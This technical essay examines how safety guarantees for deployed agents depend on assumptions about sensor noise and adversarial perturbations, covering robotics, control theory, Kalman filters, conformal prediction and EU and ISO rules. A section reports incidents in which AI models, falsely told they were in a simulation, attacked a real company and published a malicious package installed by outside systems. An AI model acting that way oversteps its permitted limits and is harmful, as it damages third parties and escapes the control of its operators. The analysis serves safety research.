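# Sensor noise, worst-case errors and deliberate deception in safety guarantees for deployed agents

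## What a safety guarantee assumes about an agent's observations

An agent is a system that acts on information about its surroundings, such as a warehouse robot, the controller of a self-driving car, or a language model that reads web pages and sends email. A safety guarantee for an agent is a statement, proved mathematically or supported by statistics, that the agent will avoid certain bad outcomes, such as hitting a wall or leaving its lane. Every such guarantee rests on an assumption about how wrong the agent's information can be. If the real errors break that assumption, the agent can still hit the wall, even if the proof is correct.

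### The loop

The state is the set of facts about the world that decide whether the agent is safe, such as a robot's true distance from a wall. The agent has no direct access to the state and instead receives an observation, such as a sensor reading, an image or a piece of text. It uses the observation to pick an action, the action changes the state, and the changed state produces the next observation. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, describes this cycle and points out that a robot's actions change both its environment and what it can observe next. Errors can therefore build up. For example, a car that misjudges its position in the lane steers slightly wrong and takes its next picture from a worse place on the road.

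Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the loop as one equation:

x(t+1) = f( x(t), g( h( x(t), e ) ) )

The state at time t is x(t), and e is the environment, which includes conditions such as fog or low sun. The perception module h turns these into an observation, the controller g turns the observation into an action, and the physics f determines the next state from the current state and the action. A perturbation is any difference between the observation the agent receives and the one a faultless channel would have delivered. Dirt on a lens and a forged satellite signal both cause perturbations.

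Miao and colleagues define safety relative to a set of environments and starting states. The system is safe over that set if no run that begins in it ever enters an unsafe state.

### The guarantee is a conditional

A guarantee is therefore a conditional statement that the safety property holds if the perturbations belong to a certain class, called the perturbation model. If the perturbations fall outside that class, the statement is still true, but it does not show whether the agent is safe.

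In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied software that uses a camera to land a simulated aircraft. They estimated from data how far off its position estimates could be under various lighting conditions, then discarded conditions until they could prove that the aircraft would land safely with any estimates within those bounds. All 30 random landings they ran under the remaining conditions were safe, while 8 of 10 under the discarded conditions broke the safety requirement. In one discarded set of conditions, the ambient light was nearly normal, but glare from the sun hid the runway features that the software uses. Results were similar for a simulated racing drone, with all 20 runs safe inside the assumed conditions and 19 of 20 failing outside them.

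The samples are small, but the gap is clear. The proof assumes that the error bounds contain the aircraft's position estimates, but even inside the kept set they contained only 92.4% of the sampled estimates, and the proof does not cover the other 7.6%.

A safety claim based on testing an agent is still conditional on assumptions, as one based on proof is. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a car that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening. This suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, but that estimate may no longer hold once other drivers get used to the car and start driving more aggressively around it.

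### A robot that must stop short of a wall

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall and must stop before touching it. It takes 25 distance readings, averages them, and stops 0.1 m short of where the average puts the wall. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. If the errors are independent, centred on zero and normally distributed, the average has a standard deviation of 0.1/√25 = 0.02 m. The robot hits the wall only if the average overstates the distance by more than 0.1 m, which is five standard deviations. The probability of this is about 3 in 10 million.

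That is a real theorem and a good one. Its premise sounds like a single assumption ("Gaussian noise"), but it makes six separate choices.

| Choice | What it settles | In the stopping theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How large an error can be | No hard limit, but a spread of 0.1 m |
| Channels | How many sensors can be wrong | The one distance sensor |
| Pattern over time | Whether errors persist | Each reading errs afresh |
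| Dependence | What the errors may react to | Nothing |
| Coverage | All perturbations or only most | All but about 3 stops in 10 million |
| Meaning | What must stay true of the observation | It still measures the distance to this wall |

Papers usually report how large a perturbation they assume, but size is a poor stand-in for harm. Research on image classifiers tends to limit the norm of a perturbation, a single number for how much the pixels change overall. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that the usual limits are unlikely to cover a rotated or shifted picture. A driver can easily read a road sign tilted by a few degrees, even though the tilt changes many pixel values in the image.

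The number of channels matters because engineers add spare sensors to make systems safer. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard argument that if two components each fail at most once in n uses, and fail independently, both fail together at most once in n² uses. If n is a thousand, that is one in a million. Fog that obscures the view of both the camera and the laser makes their failures dependent, and the joint failure rate can then rise towards one in a thousand.

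Whether averaging sensor readings removes an error depends on how the error behaves over time. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions temperature drift, which affects all of a camera's images equally. Averaging even a thousand readings doesn't remove this drift, because every reading contains it.

Some sensor noise depends on the scene, as when a dark area of an image comes out grainier or a fast object blurs. Wang and colleagues prove that allowing such dependence never raises worst-case robustness. Letting the perturbation depend on what the system has already done is a much larger step. The clearest results on this come from streaming algorithms, which summarise a long flow of data in little memory, often using random choices. Their accuracy proofs need data that does not depend on those choices, which *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial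 Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) calls "a core assumption" of the field. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) gives an example where the assumption fails. An attacker who has been flooding a few network connections starts spreading the traffic just thinly enough to evade detection. The input now depends on the algorithm's earlier answers, and through them on its random choices, so the proof no longer applies. According to that paper, the analyses had this gap for more than twenty years.

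Guaranteeing accuracy when inputs can react to an algorithm's outputs takes more memory, sometimes only a little more. *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) requires accuracy even against someone who sees every output before choosing the next input, and achieves it for several standard problems with modest extra memory. But *Separating Adaptive Streaming from Oblivious Streaming* (2021) presents a problem for which memory need grow only as a power of a logarithm if the data is fixed in advance, but must grow polynomially for every algorithm if the data can react.

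The last row of the table, meaning, is the choice that authors most often leave unstated. Those who limit pixel changes, for example, tacitly assume that the picture still shows what it showed before. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, criticizes much robustness work for using "narrow and artificial threat models" of this kind, while practical perturbations come from rain, fog or people who alter the scene itself. The sensor may still be working perfectly when someone alters the scene.

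### Most perturbations, or all of them

Coverage needs a closer look, because it changes the logical form of the claim. Write δ for the perturbation. A guarantee can take either of these forms:

- With probability at least 1 − p, the agent stays safe when δ comes from the distribution D.
- For every δ in the set S, the agent stays safe.

A probabilistic guarantee requires knowing how often each error occurs. A guarantee against every error requires only a boundary on the errors, and it covers all errors within that boundary. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the probabilistic form as robustness "to most rather than to all perturbations". *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts how large perturbations can get before any of them is harmful with how likely a randomly chosen perturbation is to be harmful.

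A classifier's accuracy under perturbations of a given size can differ greatly depending on whether the perturbations are random or chosen to cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested one image classifier with changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness scale per pixel. It kept the correct label 99.30% of the time under uniform random noise, but only 6.33% of the time when they used a ten-step search for the most damaging perturbation within the same limit. A better search could only lower the second figure. A report that says "robust to perturbations of size 8/255" could be based on either figure.

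Wang and colleagues also prove that the two forms give the same score when the probability claim has to hold for every distribution inside the limit, including one that puts all its weight on a single perturbation.

Neither form is stronger in every case. For the robot, a worst-case theorem would be "if no reading overstates the distance by 0.1 m or more, the robot always stops in time". This is almost trivially true, since the average of 25 errors below 0.1 m is itself below 0.1 m, and it covers a constant error of 0.09 m, which the noise theorem does not. But under the original bell-curve noise, about one reading in six overstates the distance by more than 0.1 m, so all 25 stay under the limit in only about one stop in 75. The worst-case theorem guarantees nothing about the other 74, although the robot is almost perfectly safe in them.

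*Science of Safe AI* notes that worst-case proofs scale badly and still need assumptions about the environment, while probabilistic ones can miss rare events and are brittle when the inputs shift. Rare events also add up, so a fleet of these robots making a million stops a day would hit a wall every three or four days even though the noise theorem still held.

### The same theorem with an offset and a mirror

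Adding a constant 0.1 m to every reading makes the wall seem farther away than it is, which is the harmful direction. Each reading still looks ordinary, because random noise alone causes an error at least that large about a third of the time. Averaging does not remove the constant error. The average is now off by around 0.1 m, which is the size of the margin, so the robot hits the wall in half of its attempts. With 100 readings, the random part of the error shrinks to 0.01 m, but the failure rate is still one half.

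The cause could be a loose mounting, a warm afternoon or a saboteur. Researchers disagree about which of these deserves the word "adversarial", but the arithmetic is the same for all three. A designer who had thought of the offset could have doubled the margin to 0.2 m and been back at 3 in 10 million. (Catching it with a monitor is a different and harder problem.)

A mirror on the wall, or a picture of a corridor, could make the wall seem 3 m farther away than it is. The readings would agree with one another as well as before, but the robot would plan to stop 2.9 m beyond the real wall and would almost certainly hit it. Widening the margin would not solve this, because a robot that keeps more than 3 m from every wall cannot work in most buildings. The assumption in the last row of the table has failed, because the readings no longer measure the distance to this wall.

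The original theorem is true in all three situations. It covers only the one with independent, centred noise.

### Where the assumption hides

Papers nearly always state the assumption, but in a place where few readers would look for a safety condition. In the robot's case, an engineer would write "reading = distance + w, with w ~ N(0, 0.1²)", and the assumptions that the offset and the mirror broke are all in the definition of w.

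*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) is a careful example of a guarantee that depends on a limit on observation error. A control barrier function is a score that is zero or higher in every safe state, paired with a rule for choosing actions that keep the score from falling below zero. The rule requires the true state, but the controller has only an estimate. Dean and colleagues therefore tighten the rule by a buffer proportional to ε(y), an upper limit on the estimation error given the measurement y. They prove that a controller that obeys the tightened rule keeps the system safe, provided that the error never exceeds ε(y), a condition that appears in the theorem but not in the title.

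Yun and Azizan (2025) warn in *ATOM-CBF* that on unfamiliar inputs the true error "can far exceed" the assumed error bound ε(y). They trained a simulated race car's perception on small round obstacles, then tested it on large squares, triangles and stars. The collision rate rose from 0% to 18%. For a simulated four-legged robot, it rose from 2% in a clear scene with a sphere to 97% in a foggy scene with a cube. The safety filter in these trials made no allowance for perception error, so the results are not evidence against Dean and colleagues' theorem. They do show that perception errors that are harmless on familiar inputs can become dangerous on unfamiliar ones.

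Yun and Azizan address this by increasing the allowance when the perception system's estimated uncertainty rises. This reduced collisions on the unfamiliar inputs to zero, though one version of the car then got stuck in 66% of its runs. Safety now depends on a different assumption, that the uncertainty estimate will rise when an input is unfamiliar.

Miao and colleagues found the same limit with a different method. Theirs learns from data which true states could have produced a given observation, and acts as if the riskiest of them were the true one. In 45 simulated driving scenarios where the original system had behaved unsafely, the method restored safety in 33. They attribute the other 12 failures to the learned sets of possible states, which did not always contain the true one.

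The workshop report describes it as "crucial" to make such assumptions explicit. Cullen and colleagues argue that a word like "guaranteed" can itself cause harm, because a company that believes its model is certifiably robust may see no need for other security measures.

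## Where the line between noise and attack is drawn

Engineers, lawyers and security researchers all call some perturbations "noise" and others "adversarial", but they don't draw the line in the same place. They use three criteria:

- By source, a perturbation is adversarial if someone causes it in order to do harm.
- By form, it is adversarial if it changes abruptly from one situation to the next, which makes it hard to model.
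- By selection, it is adversarial if it is the most harmful member of a stated set, whatever produced it.

When the robot's distance readings are all 0.1 m too long, the error is noise by source if a loose mounting caused it and an attack if a saboteur bent the mounting. Whatever the cause, the error is noise by form, because a constant error is about the easiest kind to model. It is also adversarial by selection, because no other combination of 25 errors of up to 0.1 m each shifts the average as far in the dangerous direction. The phrase "safe under adversarial perturbations" therefore means little unless the writer says which criterion it relies on.

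### Rules that sort by source

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes noise from attack mainly by source. Its Article 15 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as safety components of medical devices or software that helps decide who gets a job. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's online copy, *Article 15*, requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 requires them to be "resilient" when "unauthorised third parties" exploit weaknesses to change their use, outputs or performance.

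These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts them on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of the area they are used in, such as employment or policing, and on 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product. Separate acts are to set matching requirements for industrial robots and other machinery by 2 August 2028.

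Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the two paragraphs as separating unintended causes from deliberate ones, and call that separation artificial. The EU's older Cybersecurity Act counts accidents as cyberthreats too, yet the AI Act presumes that a system certified under it meets the cybersecurity requirement of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers that requirement. The split dates from the Commission's 2021 draft, which moved resistance to attack under cybersecurity. The 2019 ethics guidelines behind the AI Act had put it under robustness.

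Nolte and colleagues conclude that the Act is stricter about accidents than about attacks, perhaps because a provider has more control over its own errors than over other people's behaviour. Paragraph 4, on errors, requires both technical and organisational measures, while paragraph 5, on attacks, mentions only technical ones. Two identical false readings can therefore fall under different duties, with milder wording for the deliberate one. An engineer might expect stricter duties for attacks, since an attacker can look for the reading that does the most damage.

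Some cases fit neither paragraph well. An employee who is authorised to use a system but deliberately feeds it false data is not an unauthorised third party, and the data is hard to describe as a fault.

Three standards for road vehicles divide the subject. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults and malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are unsafe because their sensing or interpretation falls short, as Swift Navigation's short supplier guide, *What is ISO 21448 (SOTIF)?*, explains. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering. ISO explicitly excludes from ISO 21448 both the faults that ISO 26262 covers and cybersecurity threats.

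When a car's laser scanner reports open space where there is a wall, the cause determines which standard applies, although the controller receives the same numbers in each case. ISO 26262 covers a broken scanner, ISO 21448 covers a working scanner that misreads a polished metal wall, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers tampering with the data on its way to the car's computer.

ISO 21448 also excludes some deliberate acts. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, reproduces an example from the final draft in which a driver uses "a substitute hand" to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the steering wheel. The draft classes this as "feature abuse" and puts it out of scope. ISO 26262 does not fit either, because nothing has malfunctioned, and it is doubtful whether a dummy hand is a cybersecurity threat. The source criterion is also ambiguous here. The driver means to deceive the car but presumably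 does not mean to crash it, so the act counts as adversarial only if an intent to deceive is enough, without an intent to harm.

Research on language-model agents has a similar division. In their survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) treat "safety and robustness" and "privacy and system security" as separate dimensions. They also warn that a minor error early in an agent's work can cascade into high-impact actions. This applies equally to accidental and planted errors.

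### "Adversarial noise" that nobody causes

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, sort by form. They split each observation into what an ideal model of the surroundings predicts in state x and the noise Δ(x) that the real surroundings add. Their definitions amount to this:

- Noise is benign if, for every ε₁ > 0, there is an ε₂ > 0 such that the noise at any two states within ε₁ of each other differs by at most ε₂.
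- Noise is adversarial if there is a set of states A, and some ε > 0, such that the noise at every state in A differs by more than ε from the noise at every state x.

Taken literally, neither definition works. Any sensor with a finite range satisfies the first, because ε₂ can be as large as the range. Only an empty A satisfies the second, because x can be the same state as the one chosen from A, and the noise there would have to differ from itself. Waite and colleagues do explain the distinction clearly enough in words, saying that benign noise changes slowly across states while adversarial noise changes abruptly.

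They drew the line there for a practical reason. They wanted neural networks that imitate real noise, so that verification software could check a controller against them. A neural network is a continuous function, so one that imitates a jump also produces all the values in between, and the software has to check the controller against noise that never occurs. For blur and changes of contrast, they trained networks that generate the noisy image. For jumps, they trained a classifier to pick out the affected parts of the observation, which they overwrote with a fixed value, such as the maximum range for a stray laser ray.

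The jumps came from a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers by LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. In earlier experiments, Ivanov and colleagues had proved several controllers safe in a simulated version of the track, but some of them crashed on the real one. Metal surfaces had reflected some of the beams away, so the scans showed gaps that did not exist. Waite and colleagues report that crashes fell significantly when the earlier team covered the reflective surfaces, and say this confirms the "adversarial nature" of the noise. The drop is good evidence that reflections caused many of the crashes, but nobody had put the metal there to cause them.

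Waite and colleagues then trained their noise model on 115 recorded drives. In simulation with this noise, four controllers stayed safe in 88%, 92%, 98% and 29% of runs. On the real track, the same controllers had stayed safe in 80%, 90%, 90% and 0% of runs. The simulated figures were close to the real ones for three controllers but much too high for the worst one. They also added a network that cleans up the scans, and proved that one controller can take a right-hand turn safely from a range of starting positions.

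The proof of safety under "adversarial noise" does not cover any adversary. Its perturbation model is a fixed function of the car's position, learned from one track with one arrangement of metal, so it does not account for someone moving a metal panel to another bend.

The form criterion also classifies some real attacks as benign. Waite and colleagues deliberately count large but steady noise, such as a change in lighting, as benign. A saboteur's constant offset therefore also qualifies, even if it sends the robot into the wall half the time.

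Still, the form of the noise has some value as a warning sign. In their experiments, noise that changed abruptly disturbed the controllers more than noise that changed smoothly. Abrupt errors have endangered full-size vehicles too. In 2008, false data spikes from a faulty unit made Qantas Flight 72 pitch down.

### The disturbance as an opponent

Robust control, the branch of control theory that deals with uncertain systems, sorts by selection. The designer names a set W of possible disturbances, such as all gusts of wind up to a certain speed, and looks for the controller K that solves

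min over K of ( max over w in W of J(K, w) )

Here J is a cost, such as the greatest distance between an aircraft and its planned path. The formula describes a game in which the designer chooses a controller and an opponent then picks the disturbance that hurts it most. Another version, known as H-infinity control, sets no limit on the disturbance but compares its energy with the energy of the resulting error z. A controller that achieves level γ guarantees, for a system that starts at rest,

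Σ |z(t)|² ≤ γ² Σ |w(t)|² for every disturbance w

Control engineers model the wind acting on an aircraft as an opponent, even though it has no intent, so that they don't have to estimate how likely each gust is. A controller that can handle the worst disturbance in W can also handle every other disturbance in W, including any that a person might produce on purpose.

Under this criterion, an error is adversarial only relative to a set of allowed errors. An offset of 0.1 m is the worst error if the limit is 0.1 m, but a mild one if the limit is 3 m, so nobody can tell from a log of sensor readings alone whether a perturbation was adversarial in this sense. The worst error also depends on the agent. Readings that are too long endanger a robot that must stop short of a wall, while readings that are too short endanger one that must land gently on a floor, because it would cut its motors too early.

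Researchers often select harmful errors themselves. Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging changes to an image as a measurement, and meant no harm. AgentNoiseBench, a test for language-model agents, likewise optimises its "noise" to be harmful, so it isn't noise if selection is what separates noise from attack.

### Cases on which the criteria disagree

| Case | By source | By form | By selection |
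|---|---|---|---|
| Metal reflects a laser beam | Noise | Adversarial | Adversarial if no other pattern of lost beams is worse |
| Glare hides a runway | Noise | Adversarial | Adversarial if the set is that day's lighting conditions |
| A jammer blocks satellite positioning | Depends on the target | Adversarial | Adversarial if signals can only vanish, mild if they can be forged |
| A database entry is out of date | Noise | Unclear | Adversarial if no other old entry would do more harm |
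| A prompt wrongly rules out internet access | Noise | Benign, if the definition fits text at all | Probably close to the worst single false sentence |

The form criterion can separate even closely related disturbances. Waite and colleagues class a change of contrast over the day as benign and lens flare as adversarial, although the sun can cause both. In the landing tests by Li and colleagues, a designer who measured only overall brightness would have missed the glare that hid the runway.

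A jammer drowns out the weak signals from positioning satellites, and receivers nearby lose their position. Somebody switches it on deliberately, but often to block a particular device, such as a military drone or the tracker in a company van. A delivery robot passing the van also loses its position. Under the AI Act's wording, nobody has attempted to alter the robot's outputs, so the case seems to belong with errors and faults in paragraph 4. If the jammer's owner had been targeting the robot, the case would move to paragraph 5. In both cases, the designer has to make sure that the robot can stop safely without position data.

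The stale entry is harder to classify. Suppose a language-model agent controls access to a building, and the database still lists a permission that the security office withdrew yesterday. The entry was correct when someone wrote it, and the connection delivered it unaltered. The form of the error doesn't help much, because the definition needs a distance between observations and there is no obvious distance between "permitted" and "withdrawn". How the error is selected gives a usable answer once the designer has stated the set of possible errors. If any entry may be up to a day old, the worst case is a withdrawal that has not arrived yet, which is also the update a dismissed employee would choose to delay if they could delay one.

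### A false statement without an attacker

In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which describes a case where false context had serious results. Anthropic's models were taking capture-the-flag tests, cybersecurity exercises in which a model gets a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine to find a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

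In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as a fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

If an attack is defined by its source, nobody attacked the models, because neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about the open connection. Yet an attacker might well have chosen the same false statement, since someone who wanted a model to break into a real company would have good reason to tell it that the company was a mock-up.

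In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. It withdrew much of that judgment in an assessment published in September, after finding a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and studying the first three more closely. It now also attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

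Two of the four models, Opus 4.7 and the early Opus 4.6, had not described their surroundings as simulated. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. The early Opus 4.6 also assumed the machines it attacked were part of the exercise.

Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. The false statement was a small perturbation among many accurate observations, most of which the model could read correctly one at a time.

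Anthropic's staff also edited the records and let the models continue from there. Hints that the internet was real did not significantly change what Mythos 5 did. One unambiguous line identifying a host as live on the public internet stopped every attempt to upload the package by the original route, although in 22% of the reruns the model looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unedited reruns, and in about 67% when it saw a registration record showing that the business was years old. The rate fell to about 23% with a banner stating that access was not permitted, and to zero with a note from the operator. The model needed a clear statement of what it was allowed to attack, and none of the prompts had contained one. This kind of omission is easy to leave out of a perturbation model because no single observation is false.

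If a model were guaranteed not to attack outside systems only when its prompt described its surroundings correctly, the guarantee would not cover any of the four incidents, or a case in which a criminal told the model the same falsehood. Even a correct description might not be enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

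### What a proof depends on

Whether a theorem covers a perturbation depends on what forms the perturbation can take and what it can react to, regardless of the motive behind it.

In a single run, the starting state, the perturbations, the agent's rule for acting and any random choices it makes together determine everything that happens. The equation for the loop contains no term for motive, so two perturbations with the same values at the same moments have the same effect. If a loose sensor mounting and a deliberately bent one produce the same perturbations, they send the robot into the wall equally often.

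A guarantee covers many possible runs, so its proof must account for what the perturbation would have been if the run had gone differently. The perturbation at time t can be written as δ(t) = φ(…), where φ is a rule and the brackets contain whatever the perturbation can react to. A proof that assumes the brackets are empty may fail if they contain the agent's last action.

The last premise is that motive does not settle what is in the brackets. Accidents and deliberate acts occur at every level:

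| What the perturbation depends on | Without intent | With intent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the run | A loose mounting | An offset that a saboteur fitted last week |
| The current state | Metal that reflects at certain angles | A metal panel placed at one bend |
| The agent's earlier behaviour | Drivers who get used to a cautious car | An attacker who changes tactics after each response |
| The agent's way of choosing | A planner that favours flattering errors | An attacker who has a copy of the software |

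A planner can bias the sensor errors it acts on without any outside party being involved. Suppose a robot measures ten corridors once each and takes the one that looks widest. All ten are equally wide, and the errors are independent and centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The reading for the chosen corridor will overstate its width by about 0.15 m on average, because the robot has picked the largest of ten errors. A safety proof that treats this error as centred on zero has a false premise, although the sensor is behaving exactly as specified.

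The AI Act covers reactive errors that involve no attacker. Article 15(4), on errors and faults, requires providers of systems that keep learning to address feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Nolte and colleagues give the example of film recommendations that change what viewers like, and so change the data behind the next recommendations. A proof that assumes the data do not react to the system can fail in such a loop, as it can against a network attacker.

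If two causes can produce the same perturbations, with the same probabilities and the same ability to react, a theorem that covers one also covers the other.

### What motive changes

A security engineer can accept all of this and still insist on asking about motive, because users care about the risk of harm, and a theorem limits only part of that risk:

P(harm) ≤ P(perturbation outside the model) + P(harm with a perturbation inside it)

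The proof limits the second term, but motive has a large effect on the first. For the robot with independent, centred noise, the second term is about 3 in 10 million per stop. Suppose one robot in 10,000 has a loose mounting that adds 0.1 m to every reading, which makes it hit the wall at half its stops. The first term is then about 1 in 20,000 per stop across the fleet, well over a hundred times the second. A saboteur who could alter every mounting would raise the risk to one in two per stop.

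People with a goal can also repeat what works. A robot will rarely meet a harmful input that chance produces once in ten million stops, but someone who has discovered that input and can reproduce it may be able to use it at every stop, on every robot that runs the same software. The frequency that engineers measured beforehand would then no longer describe how often robots receive the input.

Repetition alone does not prove intent, since the misconfigured test led Opus 4.7 to the same real company four times. Noise and attacks differ more clearly after a repair. The metal beside the racing track stayed covered after the researchers covered it, and a test machine that has lost its internet connection will not look for another by itself (though the model running on it might). Nolte and colleagues think the law cannot expect complete resistance, partly because attackers keep adapting their methods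 to get past defences. A crash rate measured after the repair is therefore good evidence about future reflections but much weaker evidence about an attacker who has seen the repair.

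## Guarantees against random noise

A designer who knows how often sensor errors of each size occur can calculate how much weight to give each reading. *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (Kalman, 1960) introduced the standard method for this, the Kalman filter, which navigation systems still use.

### Prediction and correction

The filter keeps an estimate of the state and a variance that measures how uncertain the estimate is. Welch and Bishop (1995), in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, start from two equations:

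x(k) = A x(k−1) + B u(k−1) + w(k−1)

z(k) = H x(k) + v(k)

The first equation describes how the state x changes under the action u and a random disturbance w, such as wheel slip. The second describes the sensor reading z, with random noise v. The designer must know the matrices A, B and H. The disturbance and the noise must be independent of each other and of their own past values, and normally distributed around zero with known covariances Q and R.

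For the robot driving towards a wall, every quantity is a single number. If d is the estimated distance, P its variance and u the distance driven in one step, the filter repeats five operations:

1. Predict the new distance: d⁻ = d − u
2. Add the uncertainty from driving: P⁻ = P + Q
3. Compute the gain: K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R)
4. Correct the prediction with the reading: d = d⁻ + K (z − d⁻)
5. Reduce the variance: P = (1 − K) P⁻

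Suppose the robot estimates the distance at 3.00 m with a standard deviation of 0.06 m, then drives 0.50 m with a standard deviation of 0.08 m due to slip. The predicted distance is 2.50 m with a standard deviation of 0.10 m. If the sensor's standard deviation is also 0.10 m, the gain is 0.5, so a reading of 2.60 m moves the estimate to 2.55 m and lowers its standard deviation to 0.07 m. If the sensor's standard deviation were 0.20 m, the gain would be 0.2 and the estimate 2.52 m. The difference between the reading and the prediction, here 0.10 m, is the residual.

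If the robot stands still, the filter just computes a running average, as in the original stopping theorem.

When all the assumptions hold, no other estimator has a smaller mean squared error. But the readings do not appear in operations 2, 3 and 5, so an engineer can calculate the variance before the robot has moved. If a mirror makes the wall seem 3 m farther away, the filter's standard deviation is still 7 cm. The estimate eventually absorbs a constant offset in full, as the average did. Once it has, the residuals are centred on zero again, so a detector that monitors them will not detect the offset.

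Welch and Bishop explain that engineers can usually measure R by taking sample readings in advance. Q is harder to determine because nobody can observe the true state directly. Engineers often tune both until the filter performs well, whether or not they have a "rational basis" for the values. The variance that such a filter computes then depends partly on the tuning, so a safety margin of five standard deviations may not have the failure rate that the normal distribution implies.

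Most robots also have nonlinear dynamics. The usual remedy is the extended Kalman filter, which approximates the dynamics with straight lines around the current estimate. Welch and Bishop call it "ad hoc" because the errors are no longer normally distributed and the optimality proof no longer applies.

### An optimal controller without a guaranteed margin

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control adds a rule for acting. Its name lists its assumptions, which are linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and Gaussian (normal) noise. The designer chooses weights M and N and minimises

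J = long-run average of ( xᵀ M x + uᵀ N u )

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second penalises effort. The designer can separately build a Kalman filter to estimate the state and find the best feedback rule u = −Lx as if the state were known. Applying that rule to the filter's estimate gives the lowest average total penalty that any controller can achieve with the same readings.

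This guarantee applies to an average. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so given enough time the state will cross any boundary the designer cares about.

The guarantee also depends on the model of the machine being right. If the controller can measure the true state, the feedback rule tolerates large errors in that model. With one actuator, for example, the system stays stable as long as the actuator delivers more than half the force that the designer assumed. In 1978 John Doyle showed that LQG control has no guaranteed margin of this kind. His counterexample has two states and one sensor:

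rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + m u + w

y = x₁ + v

Left alone, both states grow without limit, so the controller has to act constantly. The number m is the actuator's true strength relative to the model, and the designer assumes that it is exactly 1. Let the cost be the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², and let the disturbance w have intensity σ and the sensor noise v intensity 1. The best feedback gain is then f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the best filter gain is d = 2 + √(4 + σ). The system can be stable only if both of these hold:

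d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

With q and σ both at 320, each gain is 20. The system is then stable only if m is between 0.955 and 1.0025, so an actuator 0.3% stronger than modeled makes it unstable. If the controller could measure both states, the same feedback gain would work for any m above 0.1. Increasing q and σ can make the permitted range around 1 arbitrarily narrow.

The fault is in the filter's predictions, which assume m = 1 and so leave out part of the push, (m − 1)u. This term depends on the controller's own action, but the optimality proof allows only disturbances that are independent of that action. The controller is therefore optimal under uncertainty in w and v, but the proof does not cover uncertainty in m.

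Doyle also pointed out that control engineers had often treated a lower penalty on effort, or a higher assumed disturbance, as a way to make a design more robust. In his example both make it more fragile. A particular LQG controller may still have a wide margin, but its designer has to check. (H-infinity control, which the next section covers, can include such model errors in the design.)

### Error rates from logged data

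A neural network that reads camera images has no simple noise formula, but engineers can run it on logged images whose true states they know and count its mistakes. If the network never misreads a given state in 200 logged images, the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard method for bounding a proportion, gives a 95% confidence interval for that error rate of zero to 1.8%. If there are 256 such rates and engineers need 95% confidence that all the intervals are correct at once, the upper limit for this one rises to about 4.5%.

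Conformal prediction makes the network output a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. It works in four steps:

1. Collect labelled examples that the network did not train on, called the calibration set.
2. Give each example a score for how badly the network's output fits the true label.
3. Choose a cut-off. With 99 examples and a target of 95%, it is the 95th smallest score.
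4. For each new input, output every label whose score is at or below the cut-off.

The proof uses symmetry. If the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that the rank is 95 or lower is therefore at least 95%. The proof needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed or how good the network is, though a bad network produces large sets.

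The 95% is an average over all inputs, which becomes a problem once an agent acts on the output. Suppose a human driver collected the calibration images and spent 90% of the time in the middle of the lane and 10% near the edge. The sets contain the true position 99% of the time in the middle but only 59% of the time near the edge, which averages to 95%. If a new controller spends half its time near the edge, coverage falls to 79%, even though the camera, the network and the weather are unchanged.

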